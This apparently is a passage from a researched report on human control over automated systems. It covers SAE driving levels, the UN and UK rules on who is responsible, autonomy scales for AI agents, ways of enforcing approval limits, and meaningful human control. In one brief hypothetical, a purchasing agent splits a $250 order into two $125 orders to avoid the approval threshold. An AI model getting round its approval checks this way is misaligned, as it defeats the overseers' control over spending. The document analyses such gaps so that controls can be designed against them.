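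As the levels rise, a person's duties shrink before their power to take back the driving does. The Level 3 user has fewer duties than the Level 2 driver but the same power to take over, because up to Level 3 the system must disengage as soon as the person asks. From Level 4 it may delay. For example, SAE International says that a car in a tight curve may hand over gradually, and a car in a fast, closely spaced convoy may leave the convoy first. Some Level 4 vehicles have no steering wheel, and their passengers can at most demand a stop.

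SAE International avoids the word "control" when describing these arrangements. It warns that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority. The warning is fair when the word is used without qualification. In the convoy, for example, the passenger cannot steer at that moment but can still end the trip.

### Who decides the level, and what it leaves out

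The manufacturer decides a driving feature's level. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, because it expresses what the designers intended each party to do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classed as the fallback-ready user, despite not being ready to take over. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver watching the road is at Level 4 if its designers intend the finished product to operate without one.

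For the same reason, the level does not measure safety. One Level 2 feature might miss a stationary lorry once in a thousand encounters, and another Level 2 feature once in a million. SAE International says that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and it does not allow half levels.

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga argue in *Unsafe at Any Level* (2020) that the levels mislead regulators. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had adopted SAE's scale, which they say draws attention away from the people on whom safety still depends because it is built around what the machine does. Those people are left with whatever the machine doesn't do, and the scale doesn't assess whether they can do it. The problem is clearest at Level 3, which by definition assumes that someone is ready to respond in a timely manner. Whether a person absorbed in a novel would be ready is an empirical question.

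SAE International defends J3016 as a classification that "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", and adds that nobody should call a feature unsafe or non-compliant because of its level. This answers people who read J3016 as a safety rule, but it is a weaker response to Canellas and Haga's complaint about how regulators use the scale, because SAE International itself lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the scale's purposes. When a law applies from Level 3 upwards and the manufacturer chooses the level, the manufacturer has a large influence on which law applies. It also influences whether the person behind the wheel must watch the road. Regulators can use the levels safely only if they add their own requirements about what the machine and the person can actually do.

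### UN rules for assistance and lane keeping

Much of the world's vehicle law comes from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Under a 1958 agreement, countries adopt common regulations, one country's approval authority checks each type of vehicle before sale, and the other countries accept its approval.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which are at Level 2 in SAE's terms. The driver remains responsible for the driving, so the regulation requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and stop if the driver does not react. This ability to stop does not raise the system above Level 2, because the driver's job is unchanged. The regulation also limits how the manufacturer may describe the system to customers.

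UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It first limited speeds to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

To be "ready to respond" under the regulation, a person must be in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. The car must treat them as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If they are unavailable, the car warns them, and if the warning has no effect after 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. It must then also switch off any film or game on its own screens.

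After a car issues a takeover request, it must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the person still does not take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. During this manoeuvre, it should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

These figures give the distance a car needs if nobody responds. With v for speed, a for braking and t for the wait, it is

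d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 130 km/h, v is 36.1 metres per second. The car covers 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, for a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the total is about 201 metres. The raised speed limit therefore means that a car travelling at 130 km/h must recognise the end of its operating limits more than half a kilometre ahead to give the full 10 seconds and still stop in time.

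The 10 seconds are also not guaranteed, because the car may start its stopping manoeuvre at once after a severe failure. Ten seconds is how long the machine must otherwise wait, and only takeover experiments can establish how long people need.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving systems

Regulation No. 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted two much broader instruments on "automated driving systems", SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, and the nearly identical Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include countries such as Canada where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No. 185 applies to passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks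 UN vehicle rules.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the core of the approach as the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Neither instrument sets a list of driving tests with pass marks. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" throughout its operating limits. The manufacturer must support that claim with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, run an audited safety management system, and report on performance after sale. The framework also assumes that the software does not learn on the road in ways that change how the car drives.

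This answers part of Canellas and Haga's objection. An approval authority can ask for evidence about a feature at any level, and the evidence has to cover people too. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the system must manage how the task passes between human and machine, and the manufacturer must deal with foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer whose safety case relies on a person taking over should therefore have to explain why that person will be able to. How demanding this is depends on the authorities, since "no unreasonable risk" gives them a lot of discretion.

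*Automated Driving Roles* lists the driver, the fallback user and the passenger among the users of the system, a term the UN texts reserve for humans. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) corrects a provision in the UN rules about a person looking at the area relevant to the driving task, presumably one of the checks that the person is fit to take over.

If the system cannot continue, it must carry out a safe fallback. In one table, the same list of corrections replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated" risk condition. This more modest wording suits a car that has stopped in a live lane, where the risk is lower than before but not minimal.

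Police officers are a special case because they may order a car to pull over or avoid a road. A British proposal for guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would allow a system with a fallback user to hand the driving to that person. Alternatively, a remote operator could intervene or the officer could drive.

#### Remote support

SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time and counts as the driver. A remote assistant only gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. In SAE's example, a Level 4 vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant is not driving, but their judgement determines what the vehicle does next, and a mistake could injure the passengers.

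Regulation No. 185 leaves most remote roles undefined. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a proposal whose submitter counted 19 references to "remote" in the regulation but found only one defined term, remote termination. Sandhu and colleagues explain that vehicles must allow someone to shut down the automated system from a distance and must then prevent its reactivation until authorisation returns. This power extends only to ending automated driving. The proposal asks the UN working group to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, and to clarify which of them the regulation covers.

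A second phase of work could do so, but slowly. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to a request to extend the group's mandate listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Until then, No. 185 will contain little about how many vehicles one assistant may look after or how quickly the assistant must answer, so national rules will have to fill the gap.

#### When the rules apply, and to whom

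Regulation No. 185 will be considered adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. In December 2026, six months after the vote, the regulation was therefore legally still a draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, which was wrong for Regulation No. 185.

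Once in force, it will bind all parties to the 1958 agreement except those that have objected or given notice that they will not yet apply it. The parties include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to make compliance a condition of selling vehicles at Level 3 and above. Australia is also a party but issues no approvals of its own.

The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which the technical regulation binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party should still start the process of adopting all or part of the text, and a party that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. Canada has consulted the public on the draft. China told the UN working party that its national rule builds on the draft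 and adds more detailed provisions.

### Who answers for what under the UK Act

Vehicle regulations cover which vehicles may be sold but leave open who is fined for speeding. International road traffic conventions have long assumed that every moving vehicle has a driver. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that a newer article of the 1968 convention treats that requirement as met while a compliant automated system is driving, without calling the system a driver. Each country still has to decide who takes on the driver's duties.

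The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, one of the most complete laws on this division of duties, sets its own "self-driving test" instead of using SAE's levels. A vehicle passes if its designers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A Level 2 feature fails because its driver has to monitor. The manufacturer's intention is necessary, as under J3016, but the government must also be satisfied that the vehicle can do what the manufacturer intends.

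Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also distinguishes journeys with a person who could take the wheel from those without one.

Such a person is the "user-in-charge" for the journey. They sit where they could drive but are not driving, and they commit no offence through the way the car drives itself. They must remain fit to drive because the car may issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The car must then give them enough time to take over and keep driving safely and legally until that time runs out, when they lose their legal protection. If they do nothing, the car must still deal with the situation safely.

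On a journey without such a person, for example in a robotaxi, everyone on board is a passenger and a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" oversees the vehicle. The operator is an organisation responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It need not be able to drive the vehicle remotely.

| What happens | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The car speeds while driving itself | The self-driving entity, which may face a fine or lose its authorisation |
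| The user-in-charge ignores a transition demand, and an offence follows once the time is up | The user-in-charge |
| The car has no insurance or is not roadworthy | The user-in-charge, as an ordinary driver would |
| An empty robotaxi breaks down and blocks a junction | The licensed operator, which must notice and deal with it |
| The car injures someone while driving itself | The insurer pays the victim, then may recover the money from whoever was at fault |
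| A company hides safety information from the regulator | The company, and in some cases its managers, under criminal law |

The insurance rule comes from an earlier act, passed in 2018. It lets an injured cyclist receive compensation without first proving which line of code was wrong.

For the Level 3 version of the motorway feature, the Act makes responsibility depend on timing. A driver reading a book at 110 km/h is not responsible for what the car does on the road until a transition demand is issued and the period allowed under the Act runs out. The driver then becomes responsible for everything the car does, even if still reading. The scheme's fairness therefore depends on how long that period is and whether the demand reaches the driver. The Act leaves these details to the requirements that the government attaches to each authorisation.

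Motorists cannot rely on this protection yet. *Automated Driving Roles* lists the Act as passed but the full authorisation scheme as not yet started. In the meantime, companies can run pilot passenger services under a separate permit scheme, but a permit alone does not make its holder a self-driving entity or a licensed operator.

Other places divide the same duties differently. Switzerland lets a driver stop monitoring while an approved motorway pilot is on, provided they stay ready to resume driving. France relieves the driver of specified responsibility for manoeuvres the system performs, with exceptions for emergencies and orders from the authorities. Florida treats the automated system as the vehicle's operator under its traffic code. This fills a gap in statutes written for human operators, but software cannot pay a fine. Texas also treats the system as the operator, but generally sends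 the ticket to the vehicle's owner or the company that holds the permit to operate it.

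## How is human control specified for AI agents?

AI agents have no standard controls comparable to the steering wheel and pedals in most cars. A developer has to decide what the user will be able to do, then build the controls for it, such as an approval screen, a message box or a stop button. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the role left to the user at each one.

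### Five roles for the user

The paper uses the same example request for all five levels. A user asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools (for browsing, running code and writing documents) and computer.

| Level and role | What the user can do | What gives the user that power |
|---|---|---|
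| 1. Operator | Make the plan and call on the agent for parts of it | The agent acts only when called or after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, edit what the agent produces, take over any part | A shared view of progress, and a way to pass control back and forth |
| 3. Consultant | Give advice and preferences, ask for changes | Channels for detailed feedback, such as comments and messages |
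| 4. Approver | Accept or reject consequential actions, supply passwords | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set beforehand |
| 5. Observer | Read the activity log, shut the agent down | The log and an emergency off switch |

An operator decides to look for reports first and data later, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when the operator clicks a button. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis personally. If the agent starts inventing references, the collaborator can take over its work.

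That power may disappear at level 3. A consultant can pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may be unable to edit its work directly. To postpone the data analysis, for example, a consultant has to ask the agent for a new plan. In a car, by contrast, the person can take back the driving at any moment at every SAE level up to Level 3.

A level 4 agent displays its plan without inviting comments. It contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past or needs a signature. For example, it proposes a bullet-pointed report and the user accepts or rejects the format, whereas a level 3 agent would ask what the user wanted from the report. A level 5 agent works around every obstacle and delivers the finished report, and nobody can redirect it while it works. The paper acknowledges that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Possible exceptions are closed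 test environments and material so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

In the paper, the user can also be another AI agent. An agent that seeks approval for every consequential action is at level 4 even if another AI agent gives the approval. The level alone therefore does not establish that any human has control, and a specification also has to name the person who approves the actions.

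### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues use this example to argue that autonomy is separate from capability, since the model, tools and computer stay the same in all five versions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) supports this argument with a simpler case, in which an assistant and an autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a human approves each action.

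Other researchers define autonomy by capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sets an agent's autonomy level at the most complex kind of task on which its success rate passes a threshold. By that definition, an agent gains autonomy whenever its model improves, even if it still has to ask permission before every step. The measure helps a buyer judge which tasks an agent could finish, but it doesn't show who can stop the agent.

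The distinction between autonomy and capability matters for AI companies' safety policies. Some of these policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that needs a single approval from the user. Only the first would meet this criterion, yet the two are about equally risky if the user will simply click "yes".

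### Autonomy certificates

The same paper proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

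To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", in which the developer argues that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case resembles the safety case for an automated vehicle. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal.

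The proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, measures the least human involvement an agent needs to succeed. The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent work alone. If it passes on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a standby user approves or rejects actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after, and so on until the agent passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80% and an agent scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice, it is at level 3.

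This would detect a required approval, because an agent that must wait for a "yes" gets stuck in the first round. It works badly for an agent that has no such restriction but isn't very capable. The agent in the example might be free to spend money without asking anyone but still be rated level 3 because it needs advice to do well. A certificate is supposed to state a ceiling, so the issuer would also have to check whether the agent ever takes a consequential action when nobody answers.

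Without certificates, outsiders depend largely on what developers publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded the autonomy levels, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops of 30 widely used agents. They used public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

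### The purchasing agent on four scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) names its six levels after the AI's role instead of the user's: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' levels, the consultant is the human, and the agent does most of the work.

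Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not require anyone to use them. Someone learning to drive may still need a car with no automation after fully self-driving cars are common. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous personal assistants to need a general AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. Their highest level assumes that the AI knows when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' highest level gives the agent no way to do so. Two agents rated "level 5" on these different scales could therefore treat a doubtful case in opposite ways.

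*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy, with small changes, and adds a second scale for agency. Autonomy concerns who must approve an action, while agency covers what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. At agency level 1 the agent works only with the text it receives, at level 2 it uses safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

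On this view, a human's approval does not make an action more reversible. A payment is just as hard to recover after the office manager approves it. Safin and Balta argue that designers should set the two scales together, because an agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct its errors. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run unattended because it changes no official record. An agent that can change official records is also acceptable if a person triggers every step.

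Zheng and colleagues also use permission levels from 1 to 5, and they include reversibility in the definitions of the levels. At level 3, "eyes on", each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At level 4, "mind on", people set goals and limits beforehand, and the agent may take irreversible actions without asking.

The clinic's purchasing agent needs the manager's approval above $200 and buys alone below that. These are the nearest fits on each scale.

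| Scale | $250 order | $150 order, returnable | $150 order, non-refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 (approver) | 4 | 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 (expert) | 4 | 4 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 4, agency 5 | Autonomy 5, agency 4 or 5 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first two scales give the whole agent one level, so they cannot identify the order that should worry the clinic most, the non-refundable one that nobody approves. Zheng and colleagues' scale does identify it, but the clinic could not tell from the number 4 alone whether the problem was the missing approval or the missing refund. Safin and Balta's scheme gives these separate numbers, but it lists payments at agency level 5 even though the clinic can return unopened gloves.

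The difference can change how an organisation treats the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels as one input to a risk rating, and level 4 counts as medium risk. The framework also scores an agent on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act and the reversibility of its actions, and a top score on any one of them makes the agent high risk. The purchasing agent gets the top score for authority because it can complete transactions, so it is high risk under the full method, although its autonomy level alone would make it medium risk.

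### How much autonomy people want

These scales leave open which level suits which task. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, studied this for agents in cars. They held a workshop with six experts from universities and industry, and drew five levels from it:

- Level 0: the user does the task without support.
- Level 1: the user does it with suggestions from the system.
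- Level 2: the system does it if the user approves.
- Level 3: the system does it unless the user vetoes.
- Level 4: the system does it.

Feng and colleagues' scale has no separate level for a veto. On the in-car scale, the purchasing agent is at level 2 for large orders and level 4 for small ones. If the manager had an hour to cancel each small order, the agent would move to level 3 for those orders.

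The team then surveyed 126 people with driving licences, 115 of them in Germany. Participants chose one or more acceptable levels for each of 14 functions and rated every function on 12 characteristics. They mostly wanted to keep control, and the average for most functions fell between levels 1 and 2. Weather updates had the highest average (2.77) and starting a film had the lowest (0.53), while overtaking averaged 1.48. Participants chose approval 534 times and veto 258 times.

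| As the chosen level rose, ratings for the characteristic... | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| fell steadily | Safety risk, social risk, loss of privacy |
| rose steadily | Improvement in safety, "magicality" (a pleasant surprise) |
| tended to rise | Urgency, repetitiveness |
| showed no clear trend | Relevance, need for trust, time taken, dependence on the situation, complexity |

As expected, people wanted less autonomy where a mistake could hurt or embarrass them. Surprisingly, their preferences showed no clear trend with complexity, even though it is an obvious reason to delegate a task. The survey did not vary any of these characteristics experimentally, so it cannot show that changing one would change what people want. Participants also judged functions without being given a scenario or trying an agent.

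Zepf and colleagues trained models to predict the chosen levels from the twelve ratings. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure that penalises both missed levels and wrongly predicted ones. On unseen functions, the models with reported scores reached 39% to 40%, while predicting all five levels every time would have scored 37.5%. The models were much better at ranking the functions, with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.73 between the predicted and actual averages.

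Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in preferences. Differences between people accounted for another 20%, and the remaining 60% came from individual tastes about particular functions and from noise. A designer could therefore use the characteristics to choose a default, but many drivers would want to change it. The level a driver prefers is also not necessarily safe.

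### How developers enforce a level

The weakest way to enforce a level is an instruction. The clinic could tell its agent in writing to ask before spending more than $200, but the limit would hold only while the model followed the instruction. Safin and Balta describe a stronger method, "tool fencing", which builds the limit into the tool. If the payment tool rejects every order above $200 that lacks approval, the limit holds whatever the model attempts.

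Permissions determine which tools the agent can use. The clinic can give it access to the ordering pages of approved suppliers but not to the bank account. One organisation might let a model only read its database, while another lets the same model edit its own.

Spending limits are harder to enforce when the seller and the bank belong to other organisations, which have no reason to trust the clinic's software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital records that reveal any tampering. The seller receives a mandate covering what the user wants to buy, and the payment companies receive one covering the payment, including the budget and the permitted cards. Both mandates start "open", containing only the user's limits, and become "closed" when the basket and the amount are final. If the user is absent, the agent can complete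 the purchase within those limits.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body turning AP2 into a standard, describes mandates as a lasting record of consent. They would help settle a dispute over whether the manager had authorised a purchase, but would not show that the agent had bought the right gloves.

There are two kinds of approval point, which Safin and Balta call "checkpoints" and "escalations". A checkpoint always stops the work at a fixed step, while an escalation stops it when the agent judges that it should not continue. Escalation can catch cases that nobody listed in advance, but only if the agent recognises them. In one of their examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this checkpoint as accuracy improved. The agent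 now refers only low-confidence cases to an expert, so nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes before they are emailed.

Safin and Balta accept this partly because a human recipient can correct a misdirected email. That is reasonable for a routine receipt, but a recipient cannot undo the disclosure of someone's private details. However, people who face too many checkpoints may approve out of habit.

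An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the manager approves a $900 order at ten o'clock, the clinic cuts the budget at eleven, and the software sends the order at noon. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a check when an action takes effect. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority, and a gate rejects any action approved under an old version. Authority can shrink even when nobody edits the rules. If a market crash undermines the evidence that a trading agent is safe, the system might require human approval for each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations. Shajari tested the idea only with a simulated broker, and the test showed that the gate rejects outdated orders but not that it would prevent harmful ones.

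Logs alone do not prevent bad orders, but they can let the bookkeeper find one in time to return it. A stop function takes effect immediately but can only prevent later actions. Feng and colleagues rely on it entirely at level 5 but do not specify what should happen after someone presses the switch. At the clinic, stopping the agent's program would not recover money already spent, and queued orders might still go out unless the switch also cancelled the agent's permission to pay.

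### Should levels attach to agents or to actions?

One agent can move between levels several times during a task. The purchasing agent's level depends on the size of each order, and Safin and Balta's document sorter changes level whenever its confidence drops. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an account of building an AI model with the help of AI agents, reports a similar spread on its own five-level scale. The developers judged that agents reached level 4 in running experiments and deploying the model, but stayed at level 2 or 3 in designing its architecture. The paper concludes that describing autonomy task by task is better than giving the whole workflow one level.

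The usual response is to assign levels to actions, much as SAE assigns them to driving features. This is mostly right, and it suits enforcement because permissions and approval points already apply to individual actions. The clinic's rules would then let the agent search and place orders of up to $200 unattended, require approval for larger orders, and prohibit the use of new suppliers.

But someone still has to define what counts as a single action. If the agent splits a $250 order into two of $125, both orders follow the rules and neither needs approval. The payment tool should therefore also track totals, for example by requiring approval once spending with one supplier passes $200 in a day.

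Lists of actions are also harder to compare than single levels. A certificate solves this by stating only the maximum level, but if small orders count as level 5, the purchasing agent gets the same certificate as one that can spend without limit. A more useful summary would state the largest irreversible actions an agent can take without approval. For the clinic's agent, these are non-refundable orders of up to $200 each, repeated until the budget runs out. The clinic could prevent them by having the agent save non-refundable orders as drafts for the manager, and the agent could still buy returnable gloves on its own.

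## When is human control real, and can it be measured?

Suppose the clinic adopts that rule, and the agent saves every non-refundable order as a draft. The office manager gets twenty drafts a day and approves all of them, usually within a few seconds each. Although she is in the loop, the clinic would buy the same things if a script approved every draft.

What is missing depends on why she approves everything. She may have no time to read the drafts. The drafts may show a price and a supplier but not the stock level, so reading them would not help. She may not know that these orders are non-refundable and that her click is the last chance to stop them. Or she may read every draft carefully and approve it because the agent has made no mistakes, in which case nothing is missing. The record of approvals looks the same in all these cases.

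### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), and people now apply it to many other systems. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that policymakers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

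A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Similarly, the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes. If the hospital ranks deliveries by medical urgency, its robot should change its plans when a patient's need becomes urgent, but not because one ward has sent the same request three times.

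The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them morally responsible for those effects.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone to operate or watch the system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, defines meaningful human control more narrowly, as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and finds it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them so that an operator can control them. Tracking and tracing largely avoid this paradox. The robot that runs unattended all night can meet both conditions if it follows the hospital's priorities and someone at the hospital understands what it might do. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) similarly argues that a military system with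 nobody in or on the loop can still be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will instead of replacing it.

The office manager's case is also mixed under the two conditions. The agent may track the clinic's reasons well, buying what the clinic needs at a fair price, even if the manager never reads a draft. If she does not understand what her click does, she cannot satisfy the tracing condition, but the colleague who set up the agent might. The clinic could then meet both conditions and still blame the manager for an order she had no real chance to judge.

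### Four properties of a system under control

A group of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers later turned the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. The table applies these properties to the hospital robot and suggests evidence an auditor could ask for.

| Property | At the hospital | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which says where it ought to operate as well as where it can, and stays inside it | The robot could enter patients' rooms, but the hospital has decided it should not | The written limits, and a log of every breach |
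| Humans and machine have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities | "Delivered" means that a nurse has the medicine, both to the robot and to the ward | Whether staff can predict what the robot will do next |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | A supervisor who answers for deliveries can check and refuse them | Proposals per hour, and the time a proper check takes |
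| The machine's actions link explicitly to people who know they are responsible | Each trip has a record of who requested it, who approved it and who set the rules | A sample of trips, traced back to named people, with interviews |

The third property, which addresses the manager's problem, is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Suppose software sends a supervisor 60 proposed deliveries an hour, and checking each one properly takes a three-minute call to the ward. She can check at most 20 an hour. If the hospital holds her responsible for all 60, it makes her responsible for 40 decisions she cannot properly make, even though she has full authority to refuse any of them.

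The fourth property requires that people who make decisions about the robot know, before it acts, that they are responsible for the consequences. It also requires that investigators be able to trace the robot's actions back to those decisions after an accident. Logging every decision helps investigators, but logging alone cannot make people aware of their responsibility when they decide.

The group regards all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and the group does not specify how much of each is enough.

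### Calvert's nine principles

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and health care, and derived nine principles for applying the concept to any autonomous system:

- Distinguish "proximal" control, by people close to the operation, from "distal" control, by designers, regulators and society.
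- Meet the tracing condition.
- Meet the tracking condition, and let people challenge the system's behaviour.
- Consider the whole system, including its parts and how they interact.
- Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them.
- Keep improving control, through deliberate changes by designers and regulators and through what users and learning machines pick up from experience.
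- Involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation.
- Make the roles of human and machine explicit wherever they control something jointly.
- Build in redundancy, so that control survives a failure.

Several of these cover things the four properties barely mention. Redundancy matters when the hospital supervisor's tablet goes dead, because passers-by can still stop the robot by touching it. Improvement matters after a near miss. The supervisor may learn to watch for the same problem, but the hospital also needs a way to change the robot's limits, and the provider may need to change the robot's software.

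Calvert sketches how a hospital might apply the principles to AI diagnosis. The hospital establishes whether the physician, the hospital or the provider is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. It then requires a physician to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and has the software alert clinicians when its confidence is low. Finally, doctors, administrators, regulators and patient groups help revise the arrangement. The sketch is sensible, but a physician could meet the approval requirement by approving every diagnosis without reading it.

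### Are these conditions too vague to audit?

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control lacks sufficiently explicit guidelines. Calvert agrees that it still does, and quotes the military researcher Merel Ekelhof's warning that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context".

An auditor could assess tracing fairly well by picking twenty of the robot's trips at random, asking who was responsible for each, and interviewing those people about what the robot can do and what they would do if it went wrong. For automated driving, Calvert and colleagues have proposed a score for how much meaningful control each person connected with a vehicle can exert over it.

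Tracking is harder, as Calvert acknowledges, because someone has to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. Once the hospital has written them down, an auditor can test the robot with pairs of cases that differ in one respect. The robot should treat two requests differently if they differ only in medical urgency, but not if they differ only in which ward sent them.

Such a test shows whether the robot follows the hospital's written reasons, but not whether those reasons are the right ones. A ward manager wants supplies quickly, while a patient wants a quiet corridor at three in the morning, and no test of the robot can settle whose reason should come first. If the hospital's reasons are bad, a robot could follow them perfectly and still do things that most people would find unacceptable.

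The objection is therefore too strong when the conditions are used as a list of things to investigate. It is much more convincing against a law that simply required "meaningful human control", because two competent auditors could examine the same robot and disagree about whether it passed. A number would make their results easier to compare.

### A formula for the human's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a numerical measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much a person actually contributes to the outcome, as opposed to what their job description makes them answerable for.

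The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an outcome has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. With Z for what the combined system ends up doing, the human's share is

share = H(Z | everything the machine contributed) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for someone who knows the machine's part. Douer and Meyer assume the system has no source of noise other than the human, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the human. In the full definition, the machine's part includes everything it measured, inferred and chose. If the machine passes on a single recommendation Y and the human makes the final decision, the ratio reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

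Suppose the robot's software recommends either sending a delivery or holding it, each half the time. The supervisor departs from each recommendation 10% of the time. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

Half the deliveries still go out, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the supervisor's share is 0.47. Her share is this high even though she changes only one outcome in ten, because even occasional changes make the outcome much less predictable from the recommendation.

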